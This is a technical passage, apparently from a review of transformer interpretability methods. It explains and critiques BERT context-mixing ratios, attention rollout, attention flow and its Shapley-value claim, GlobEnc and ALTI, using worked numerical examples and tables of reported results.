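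The researchers listed the token pairs whose connection the feed-forward network strengthened most, and one researcher sorted the top 50 in each layer by hand. In BERT's lower layers, many pairs were fragments of one word or parts of a fixed phrase, such as "soap" and "opera" or "outer" and "space". In layer 11, many were the same word at two positions, such as "highway" and "highway". How often two words occur together explained little of the strengthening, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.14. In the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the network in layer 12 strengthened the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position.

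So the feed-forward network seems to select context that helps build words and phrases. The hand-sorted categories are weaker evidence than the correlations, because the researchers chose them after seeing which pairs the network strengthened.

### How later steps undo the change

Much of the change disappears before the end of the layer. The difference from the pattern before the feed-forward network first grew, then shrank once the measure included the residual connection and normalization. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the other models they tested.

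One reason is that the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is large. In most layers of BERT-base and GPT-2, it was more than twice as long as the network's output, so the old pattern outweighed the new one. The difference was smaller in layers 10 and 11 of BERT, where the network had some of its largest effects.

The other reason is that the feed-forward network produces extreme values in a few dimensions, and the learned weights $\gamma$ of the following normalization tend to be small in those dimensions. In the BERT layers where the network had the largest effects, the correlation between the weights and the average size of the output ranged from −0.45 to −0.78. The researchers then left out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest weights, about eight out of 768. The network's average effect dropped to 0.09 in BERT, less than half its earlier size, and almost vanished in GPT-2,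 at 0.02. BERT's two normalizations also partly counteract each other, so a measure that stops halfway through the layer can be misleading.

The paper takes the cancellation as a sign of redundancy in the design. The measurements don't establish this, because they compare only where the parts of a vector come from. A feed-forward network could add important facts about "Tokyo" to a hidden state without changing the balance between "Tokyo" and the other tokens.

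The paper's appendix also has an error in its formula for the second residual connection. The vector that bypasses the feed-forward network already contains parts from every position, but the formula includes only the part from the token's own position, so the parts don't add up to the layer's output. If the paper's code has the same error, the figures for the steps after the feed-forward network could change, but the 0.21 for the network itself would not.

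### What does the residual connection carry?

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* rejects the conclusion that BERT mostly preserves tokens. It argues that the residual connection dominates the ratio but carries an already mixed vector, so a low ratio in layer 9 means only that the layer adds little context to a vector that may already contain a lot.

The same paper illustrates this with sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical tests. One word in each sentence determines the right answer. In "Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair", the answer is "has" rather than "have" because "Kristen" is singular. Small classifiers then had to predict from the hidden state at [MASK] whether the answer was singular or plural. Their score measures how much the hidden states shorten a coded list of the answers. A score of 1 means the list is no shorter, and a score of 2 means it is half as long.

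In a BERT model trained further on this task, the score rose from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. The input vector for [MASK] contains nothing about "Kristen", so all the information behind the 2.03 must have come from other positions in earlier layers. That information would still count as the position's own part in the context-mixing ratio for layer 9, because it arrives through the residual connection. This explains how BERT can predict the missing word from the context even when at least 70% of the vector at [MASK] is its "own".

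A second argument against including the residual connection is less convincing. The paper measured, layer by layer, what share of each contribution score fell on the decisive word, and correlated this with the classifiers' success. In BERT without further training, the correlation was 0.52 for the norm-based scores of the attention heads. Including the residual connection lowered it to −0.35, and adding normalization as well brought it to 0.12. But the residual connection changes only the score that [MASK] gives itself. The scores of "Kristen" and "chair" shrink only because the paper then scales all the scores to sum to one. The test therefore shows that the residual connection makes differences between context words harder to see, not that the ratio is wrong about how much one layer adds. Value Zeroing, the paper's own measure, avoids the issue by leaving the residual connection in place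 and removing only what one token contributes to the others.

The two sides largely address different questions. The ratio is good evidence that attention maps overstate how much a single layer changes a hidden state. This agrees with Brunner and colleagues' finding that most hidden states can be matched to their counterparts one layer below without any training. But it does not show that 81% of the vector at "dog" is about "dog", except perhaps in the first layer, where the residual connection carries the input vector itself.

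The final hidden state can be mostly context even if every layer has a low mixing ratio. If all twelve layers of BERT-base kept 81.2% and the shares multiplied, about 8% of the input vector would be left at the end. Brunner and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 10.7%, from gradients, though the agreement may be partly luck because the two methods define a share so differently. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used ALTI, another vector-based method, to combine contributions across the layers of a translation model's encoder. In that encoder, 41% of the last layer's input contribution came from the token at the same position. The paper contrasts this with Brunner and colleagues' figure of about 10%, but the model, the task and the measure all differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them.

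Length also doesn't show how important an addition is. BERT needs very little information from "Kristen" to choose between "has" and "have", so a short vector in the right direction may be enough. A few extreme dimensions can also make a vector long without distinguishing one token from another. If some of the length of the token's own part comes from these dimensions, as it could, the ratio would understate how much the context changes the part of the vector that distinguishes tokens.

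### Newer encoders

Nobody appears to have published a context-mixing ratio for ModernBERT, an updated encoder introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with BERT's 3.3 billion words, and kept the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP]. *BMFM-DNA* (2025), which uses the same design for DNA sequences, describes two changes that matter for mixing. The layers normalize vectors before the attention and feed-forward steps instead of after them, and most layers restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens. In the DNA model, every third layer attends to the whole sequence.

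With normalization placed first, the output of the attention step is simply

$$u_i = e_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_{i,j}$$

where the heads compute $t_{i,j}$ from normalized vectors. Nothing scales the old vector back down after the addition, so it can grow from layer to layer. If the context adds a vector of length 2 to an own part of length 10, the ratio is 17%. If the own part has grown to 40, the same addition gives only 5%. Balogh found growth of this kind in GPT-2 Medium, where the part of the vector beyond the token's embedding became longer with depth. The ratio in a model like ModernBERT might therefore fall towards the top even if its attention heads did as much work as before.

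The window would make little difference in short texts such as the MRPC pairs, where nearly every position could still attend to every other. In a long text, most positions could not attend to [CLS] or [SEP] in the restricted layers. Heads with nothing useful to add would have to attend to something else, perhaps the position itself or nearby punctuation.

The closest existing measurements are of other kinds of models. The 2023 analysis of feed-forward networks found broadly similar cancellation in GPT-2 and OPT, which also normalize first but process text only from left to right. It left models with local attention to future work. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applied norm-based scores and Value Zeroing to speech models that normalize first, including their encoders. Its norm-based score covers only the attention heads, so it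 leaves out the residual connection, which made the largest difference in BERT.

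## How do attention rollout and attention flow combine the layers?

The context-mixing ratio describes one layer at a time, so it can't show how much each input token contributed to a hidden state near the top of BERT. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods that combine the layers, using only the attention weights and a fixed allowance for the residual connection. Attention rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow between a hidden state and each input token.

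In a small model trained to choose singular or plural verbs, both methods matched blank-out scores much better than the last layer's attention weights did. But both depend heavily on the assumed strength of the residual connection, and in a deep model rollout can give every position nearly the same scores.

### One matrix per layer

Both methods start by averaging a layer's attention heads. If $A^{l,h}$ is the matrix of attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, the average for BERT-base is

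$$\bar{A}^l = \frac{1}{12} \sum_{h=1}^{12} A^{l,h}$$

Row $i$ holds the average weights that position $i$ gives to all positions, and it still sums to one.

To include the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema simplified the layer to a sum of the old vectors and their attention-weighted average. With the hidden states after layer $l$ as the rows of a matrix $E^l$, this gives

$$E^l = E^{l-1} + \bar{A}^l E^{l-1} = \left(I + \bar{A}^l\right) E^{l-1}$$

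where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of $I + \bar{A}^l$ sum to two, so they divided it by two:

$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,\bar{A}^l + 0.5\,I$$

The factor of one half therefore comes from the simplification, not from a measurement. In a real layer, the value and output matrices determine the length of the attention output relative to the old vector.

### Attention rollout

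Rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first. For a model with $d$ layers,

$$R = \hat{A}^d \, \hat{A}^{d-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the contribution of input token $j$ to the hidden state at position $i$. Matrix multiplication multiplies the weights along each route from the hidden state down to the token, then adds up the results for all routes. If BERT's layers worked like the simplified layer, rollout would give the exact proportions in which the input vectors make up each hidden state.

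Take a model with two layers and three tokens, a, b and c. The first layer's average attention weights, before and after the allowance for the residual connection, are

$$\bar{A}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.55 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, position a gives the weights (0.2, 0.8, 0.0), with the last one rounded to zero. The allowance turns them into (0.6, 0.4, 0.0). The rollout for a is then 0.6 times the first row of $\hat{A}^1$ plus 0.4 times the second:

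$$0.6 \times (0.6,\, 0.3,\, 0.1) + 0.4 \times (0.05,\, 0.55,\, 0.4) = (0.38,\, 0.40,\, 0.22)$$

Token c contributes 0.22 to position a, but the second layer's attention weights don't show this because a gives c no weight there. Of the 0.22, 0.16 comes through b, whose first-layer vector contains much of c, and 0.06 comes through a's own first-layer vector.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that can flow along that connection. The flow into each intermediate hidden state must equal the flow out of it. An input token's contribution to a hidden state is the maximum flow between the two within these limits.

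The capacity of a single route is its smallest weight, not the product of its weights. In the example, two routes lead from the top hidden state at a to each input token, one through a and one through b in the middle. They share no connection, so their capacities add up:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{a:} \quad & \min(0.6,\, 0.6) + \min(0.4,\, 0.05) = 0.65 \\ \text{b:} \quad & \min(0.6,\, 0.3) + \min(0.4,\, 0.55) = 0.70 \\ \text{c:} \quad & \min(0.6,\, 0.1) + \min(0.4,\, 0.4) = 0.50 \end{aligned}$$

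Dividing these by their sum gives 0.35, 0.38 and 0.27. In deeper models, routes to the same token share connections, so calculating the flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm instead of simply adding the routes' capacities.

Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow spreads its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout gives sharper distinctions. The capacities help explain this, because a hidden state's outgoing capacities sum to 1, so no token can score more than 1. A token also can't receive more than the sum of its column in $\hat{A}^1$, which is 0.85 for a, 1.05 for b and 1.10 for c. A deep model has so many routes that these may be the only limits. Tokens b and c would then both score 1, whichever hidden state the flow started from.

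Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of rollout as $O(d \cdot n^2)$ and that of flow as $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$, for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. The rollout figure matches computing the scores of a single hidden state, which means multiplying one row through all the layers. Computing the full matrix takes $O(d \cdot n^3)$ with ordinary multiplication. Ignoring constant factors, a 58-token text in BERT-base takes about 40,000 steps for one row of rollout and 1.6 billion for flow.

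Flow is still practical for short texts. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) computed it for GPT-2 on a sentence of about a dozen words in one to two seconds, using a personal computer. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), who worked with much larger generative models in *ATMAN*, dismissed it as infeasible.

### The first tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder with eight heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", it used the final hidden state at [CLS] to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, and it was right 96% of the time. This task suits the purpose because one word, "key", determines the answer, while relying on "cabinets" would give the wrong one.

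For 2,000 sentences, they compared the scores of the input tokens at [CLS] with blank-out scores. The table gives the average rank correlation at each layer.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

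At the last layer, both methods did far better than attention weights. The last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.46 for attention weights, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow is more reliable than rollout. The gradient correlations and the middle-layer results support this, but at the last layer rollout and flow agreed equally well with the blank-out scores.

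However, attention weights from the first layer alone matched the blank-out scores almost as well as rollout through all six layers did. The model may have found the subject in its first layer, where attention weights still correspond to input tokens.

The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in that column comes entirely from the rank of one token, [CLS]. In the first layer, rollout and flow only average the attention weights with the identity matrix, which moves [CLS] to the top of its own ranking and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The improvement in higher layers may come partly from [CLS] moving down again as the allowance for the residual connection fades.

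The methods did much worse on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, that had been further trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 sentences, the average last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The correlations varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so each average is uncertain by about 0.02, and rollout and flow have at best a small advantage over attention weights.

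It is not clear why the two experiments differ so much. Sentiment often depends on several words, and DistilBERT is a larger model whose attention heads learned from general text. The gradients may also be a poor standard of comparison for DistilBERT.

Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how BERT fills in a masked pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [MASK] book", rollout and flow both gave more weight to the person who matched the pronoun BERT predicted. In "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", only flow did. Two sentences are too few to show which method is better.

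### The assumed share of the residual connection

In the three-token example, the token with the highest rollout score changes with the share that one assumes for the residual connection:

| Share of the residual connection | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.709 | 0.232 | 0.059 |

The attention weights are the same in every row. The ranking from flow also changes, and with a share of 0.8 the values are 0.86 for a, 0.28 for b and 0.20 for c. The last row of the table is closest to BERT, where, by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, other positions supply only about 19% of the vector.

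The error grows with depth. Rollout weights the residual connection and attention equally in each layer, so over 12 layers its product is an average over $2^{12}$, or 4,096, combinations of the two. Only one uses the residual connection throughout, so this direct path from a token to its own final hidden state has a weight of 0.02%. With a residual share of 0.8, its weight would be $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%.

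Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the fixed half with a share $\lambda_l$ that they estimated for each layer from the vectors in the model:

$$\hat{A}^l = (1 - \lambda_l)\, I + \lambda_l \bar{A}^l$$

They compared the resulting scores with measured token influence in 30 combinations of decoder models and datasets, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much weight one has to move, and how far along the text, to turn one profile into the other. The average distance was 0.09 with the estimated shares and 0.62 for rollout without a residual connection. Compared with the fixed half, the estimated shares also reduced the distance by about 85%.

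This is good evidence that the residual share matters, but it has two limitations. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared profiles averaged over many texts, so their result concerns which positions matter, not which words matter in a given sentence. They also included the value and output matrices in the layer scores for models with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order in recent decoders, and part of the improvement in those models may come from including these matrices.

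### Heads, vectors and signs

A plain average of the heads gives a head that adds almost nothing to the hidden state the same weight as one that changes it a lot. This is a serious problem in BERT, where many heads direct most of their attention to [SEP] but multiply it by a short vector, and so add little. Rollout counts this attention in full, so it passes on the contributions it assigned to [SEP] in lower layers as if they had entered the hidden state.

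To apply rollout to a single head, Abnar and Zuidema suggested using that head's weights in its own layer and the average of all heads in every layer below, because each layer combines its heads' outputs before passing them to the next layer.

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) weights each head by the size of its gradient with respect to the predicted class. Jo, Jang and Park tested this on a Vision Transformer, which splits an image into patches and treats them as tokens. When they removed pixels in order of score, the area under the class probability curve was 10.64 with their method and 12.17 with ordinary rollout (lower is better). When they inserted pixels in the same order, it was 12.16 with their method and 11.97 with ordinary rollout (higher is better). The improvement may not come from the head weights alone, because their algorithm also adds the identity matrix after each multiplication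 instead of before it.

Rollout and flow also leave out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks, the normalization and, as *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out, the final classifier. Abnar and Zuidema suggested building the attention graph from effective attention, but effective weights can be negative, and attention flow uses the weights as capacities, which can't be. Rollout can multiply any table of layer scores, so later methods apply it to scores that include the value vectors.

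Because every number in the product is positive or zero, rollout can't represent cancellation either. In the example, token c reaches the hidden state at a by two routes, with weights of 0.06 and 0.16, and rollout adds them to get 0.22. If the value matrices made the two contributions point in opposite directions, their sum would have a size of only 0.10.

Rollout's scores don't depend on what the model predicts. If a classifier chooses between "positive" and "negative", rollout gives the same scores for both answers. Deiseroth and colleagues blame this for rollout's tendency to highlight irrelevant tokens. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes a related method, GAE, which multiplies the attention weights by their positive gradients with respect to the output before applying rollout.

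Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score for how much each token contributed to a hidden state shouldn't change with the output being explained. But Abnar and Zuidema's test uses blank-out scores, which measure how much the output depends on each token, so a perfect measure of contribution could still do poorly on it.

### Why deep rollouts can look alike

Multiplying many attention matrices can make the rows of the result almost identical. Rollout would then assign nearly the same mixture of input tokens to "dog", "hairy" and every other position. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed this effect with a standard tool from the theory of random processes, the Dobrushin coefficient:

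$$\kappa(R) = 1 - \min_{i,k} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \min\left(R_{i,j},\, R_{k,j}\right)$$

The sum is the overlap between two rows, and the coefficient is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if any two rows have no token in common. In the three-token example, the first two rows of $\hat{A}^1$ have the smallest overlap, $0.05 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.45$, so the coefficient is $1 - 0.45 = 0.55$.

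Let $v$ be the average of all the rows of $R$. Biccari and colleagues show that

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| R_{i,j} - v_j \right| \;\le\; \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\, \kappa(R)$$

The coefficient is therefore small exactly when every row is close to $v$. This common row can put nearly all its weight on a few tokens, so a rollout map may show a clear pattern and still reveal almost nothing about how positions differ.

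The coefficient of the whole product can't exceed the product of the layers' coefficients, which gives the bound

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{d} \frac{1 + \kappa(\bar{A}^l)}{2}$$

Each factor is below one because the softmax gives every position some weight on every other. Even so, the rows may not become identical as layers are added, because infinitely many factors below one can have a product above zero. For example, the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on approaches 1/2. The bound does shrink to zero if all the coefficients $\kappa(\bar{A}^l)$ stay below some fixed number less than one. Layers in which each position attends mainly to itself or to its neighbour have coefficients close to one, so they do little to make the rows alike.

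Biccari and colleagues measured the coefficient in models that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They averaged the rollout matrices over all test cases. The coefficient fell from 0.17 in models with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 layers and 0.0000015 with 20.

These values are close to what the assumed residual share of 0.5 would produce by itself. If all rows of each attention matrix were identical, only the identity matrix would keep the positions distinct, and the coefficient after $d$ layers would be exactly $0.5^d$. This is 0.125 for 3 layers, 0.00049 for 11 and 0.00000095 for 20. With a residual share of 0.8, the coefficient for 20 layers would be 0.012, more than 10,000 times as much. How quickly the rows become alike in these models therefore depends mostly on the assumed residual share.

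The models worked about equally well at every depth, explaining 69% to 70% of the variation in age. Rollout's rankings of all 72 measurements had almost no correlation with those from a gradient-based method, although the two methods shared between half and three quarters of their top six. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat rollout as a description of how attention weights combine, not as a faithful explanation of the prediction.

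They didn't study BERT, whose attention rows may differ more. If its rows were identical in every layer, the coefficient after 12 layers would be 0.0002 with a residual share of one half and 0.07 with a share of 0.8. Brunner and colleagues' gradient measure shows that BERT's final hidden states do differ in their sources, since a token contributes about six times the average to the last hidden state at its own position. So if rollout gave all positions of BERT nearly the same scores, that would be a fault of the method.

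### Early tokens in decoders

In a decoder, the common row has almost all its weight on the first token. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0, 0, ...). Every later position puts some weight on the first token, and any weight that rollout assigns to that token stays there in all the layers below.

For example, suppose an input has two tokens. In every layer, the first position attends only to itself, and the second divides its attention equally between the two. Allowing for the residual connection, the second position's row of the attention matrix is (0.25, 0.75). After 12 layers, rollout assigns $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, of the second position's hidden state to its own token and 97% to the first token.

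In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result for attention without residual connections. If the model's weights stay within fixed limits, the share of every token except the first shrinks exponentially with depth, whatever the text. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't prevent it.

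Real decoders don't collapse this completely, which Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute to the residual connection. In their model, the collapse happens exactly when the sum of the layers' attention shares $\lambda_l$ grows without bound as layers are added. Ordinary rollout uses a fixed share of one half, so it collapses too, but more slowly. With the shares they estimated for real models, the first and the most recent tokens usually contributed more than those in the middle.

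Abnar and Zuidema warned that both their methods favour early tokens in decoders and recommended correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token. Metzger and colleagues built such a correction into attention flow, requiring that all tokens get the same score if all attention weights are equal. Even with this correction, the first token contributed most in GPT-2 regardless of the input, which fits the unusually large attention that first tokens receive in decoders.

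BERT doesn't have this particular bias, because every position can attend to every other. Wu and colleagues also studied models in which a group of opening tokens is visible to all positions. In those models, the weight converges to the whole group, with some on each token in it. In BERT, all tokens belong to such a group.

### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has a stronger theoretical basis than rollout. They claimed that its scores are Shapley values, which average how much each player of a game adds to a joint payoff over every possible order of joining. For token $i$ among $n$ tokens,

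$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens that joined before $i$ and $v$ is the payoff. This is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For instance, a token that never adds anything gets zero, and the values add up to the whole payoff.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky took the tokens of one layer as the players and the total flow through them as the payoff. Their proof assumes that blocking one token doesn't change how much can flow through the others, since tokens in the same layer have no direct connection. Metzger and colleagues showed that this assumption is wrong, because tokens can share limited capacity elsewhere in the network. Suppose two tokens can each pass 0.5 to the same hidden state, but only 0.5 can leave it. Whichever token is added first contributes 0.5 to the flow, and the other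 then contributes nothing.

The three-token example has the same problem. The separate flows are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.50, which add up to 1.85, but only 1 can leave the top hidden state at a. Tokens a and b already fill this capacity together, so c adds nothing if it joins last. Averaging over all six orders gives the true Shapley values:

| | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention flow | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
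| Shapley value of the total flow | 0.417 | 0.342 | 0.242 | 1 |

Even the ranking changes, with a now ahead of b.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ran the algorithm once for all tokens and used the amount that passed through each token as its score. These scores add up to the total flow, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, pointed out that they aren't unique. In the example, the total flow is always 1, but token c can receive anything from 0 to 0.50, depending on how the algorithm routes the flow. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht reversed the direction of the network, the scores changed for every sentence they tried. Abnar and Zuidema's original scores are unique because they calculated the maximum flow to each token separately, and that maximum has only one value.

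Azarkhalili and Libbrecht made the solution unique by adding a term to the quantity that the algorithm maximizes. With $f_e$ for the flow along connection $e$, $u_e$ for its capacity and $\mu$ for a small positive number, they maximize

$$\text{total flow} + \mu \sum_e \left[ \log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e) \right]$$

The logarithms fall without limit as a flow approaches zero or its capacity, so the best solution uses every connection a little.

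Ethayarajh and Jurafsky then prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but we learn little about the model from the proof. They calculate the flow once and define the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of its members' scores. Each token therefore adds its own score regardless of the order in which tokens join the group, and the same would be true of any list of numbers. Metzger and colleagues prove a similar result for separate flows and call it trivial for this reason. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also acknowledge that their payoff is the total flow, not whether the prediction is correct. The division of the flow would therefore meet the Shapley fairness conditions even if the flow misrepresented the model.

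### Attention flow with gradients

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's more useful change was to the capacities. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and averaged the results over the heads. They tested this on five text classification datasets by masking the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of the tokens and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average fall, and a larger fall is better.

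| | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow with gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than plain attention weights on four of the five datasets, and flow did better on four. The table uses the paper's own version of flow, which has the logarithmic term and leaves the identity matrix for the residual connection out of the capacities, so it isn't quite the method that Abnar and Zuidema tested.

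Adding gradients improved flow on every dataset. Flow with gradients beat all eleven other methods in the comparison, including integrated gradients, on every dataset except Yelp. Some advantage was likely, because the gradients depend on the prediction that the test measures, which rollout and plain flow don't use.

A second test masked the lowest-scoring tokens, which should change the prediction as little as possible. Flow with gradients again did best on four datasets. Plain flow's two figures for Amazon are unreliable because they are identical to those from the first test, which looks like a copying error.

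## Can a hidden state be divided among the input tokens?

Any hidden state of BERT can be split exactly into a sum of vectors, one for each input token, but there are many ways to do this. The result depends on conventions for treating attention weights, learned constants and nonlinear steps. Attention rollout avoids the problem by leaving out the vectors. GlobEnc and ALTI, both from 2022, use the vectors within each layer but reduce each vector to a single number before combining the layers. DecompX, from 2023, keeps a separate vector for every input token all the way to the classifier's output.

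### GlobEnc: lengths at the end of the layer

The 2021 analysis behind the context-mixing ratio splits $u_i$, the vector after a layer's first normalization, by source. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the part of $u_i$ that comes from position $j$. In GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues extended this split to the end of the layer and used the length of each part after the second normalization as its score:

$$g_{i,j} = \left\lVert \frac{p_{i,j} - m(p_{i,j})}{s\left(u_i + \text{FFN}(u_i)\right)} \odot \gamma_2 \right\rVert$$

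Here $\gamma_2$ is the second normalization's learned weights and $\text{FFN}(u_i)$ is the feed-forward network's output. GlobEnc doesn't divide this output among the positions, because the network's activation function has no exact split. The network affects the parts at position $i$ only through the standard deviation $s$, which they all share, so it can't change their relative sizes within a layer.

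GlobEnc then multiplies the layers' tables of scores, as rollout does. It doesn't add an identity matrix, because $p_{i,i}$ already includes the residual connection at its actual size.

To see which components matter, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the logical relation between two sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They compared the final scores for [CLS], whose hidden state the classifier uses, with the length of gradient times input for the correct class. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two.

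| Included in each layer's scores | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, residual share fixed at one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, residual share fixed at one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths and the actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
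| The same with the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row is ordinary rollout, which does no better than chance on MNLI and worse than chance on SST-2. Most of the improvement comes from including vector lengths and the actual residual connection.

### Two normalizations that counteract each other

The strangest result in the table is that including the first normalization in the scores lowers the value from 0.73 to −0.21, but including the second as well raises it to 0.77. Modarressi and colleagues looked for the cause in the learned weights. In each normalization, a few of the 768 weights are at least three standard deviations from the average. In these dimensions, the weights of the two normalizations have a strong negative correlation, so a dimension that one magnifies tends to be shrunk by the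 other.

A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first normalization multiplies them by (10, 1), the second multiplies them by (0.1, 1), and nothing else changes them. The parts (1, 1) and (0.2, 3) have lengths of about 1.4 and 3.0. After the first multiplication they are (10, 1) and (2, 3), with lengths of about 10 and 3.6, so the shorter part has become the longer one. The second multiplication restores the original vectors and their ranking.

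Modarressi and colleagues offer this cancellation only as a likely explanation, but another of their results supports it. When they compared single layers with single-layer gradient scores, the version with only the first normalization again matched much worse than the others, so the drop doesn't come from multiplying the layers together.

The first normalization lowered the context-mixing ratio only from 22.3% to 18.8%. That ratio compares a position's own part with the sum of all the others, so it can stay nearly the same while the order of the other positions, on which the correlation depends, changes completely.

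Combining the layers also raised the correlation between GlobEnc's scores and the gradients. On SST-2, it was 0.41 for layer 12 alone and 0.77 for the product of all twelve layers. The product through layer 6 had already reached 0.74. Modarressi and colleagues concluded that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early and that later layers only slightly adjust their order.

### ALTI: closeness to the output

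A long part can point away from the vector that it helps to form, and length alone doesn't show this. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore scored each part by its closeness to the output. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), uses the same parts $p_{i,j}$ and stops at the first normalization, where the output is $u_i$:

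$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert u_i \rVert_1 - \lVert u_i - p_{i,j} \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; \lVert u_i \rVert_1 - \lVert u_i - p_{i,k} \rVert_1\right)}$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, so $\lVert u_i - p_{i,j} \rVert_1$ is the Manhattan distance between the part and the output. A part scores zero if it is no closer to the output than the zero vector is. The scores at each position sum to one, and ALTI multiplies the score tables of all the layers together.

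Suppose two parts, (3, 1) and (−1, 1), add up to the output (2, 2). Their ordinary lengths are $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so a score based on length gives them 69% and 31%. For ALTI, the output has a Manhattan length of 4. The first part is at a distance of $1 + 1 = 2$ from it and the second at a distance of $3 + 1 = 4$:

$$4 - 2 = 2, \qquad 4 - 4 = 0$$

ALTI therefore gives the first part 100% and the second 0%.

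With Manhattan distance, one can calculate the score one dimension at a time. A number with the same sign as the output's counts in full as long as it isn't larger in magnitude, and a number with the opposite sign counts against the part. The second part gains 1 in the second dimension and loses 1 in the first, so it scores zero, but it still affects the output, which would be (3, 1) without it.

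Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for abandoning length. One is that the parts of a hidden state can point in quite different directions from the output, and a measure should take this into account. Complete hidden states in these models point in similar directions, so even random pairs tend to have a high cosine, but the parts are spread much more widely, almost evenly in the first layers.

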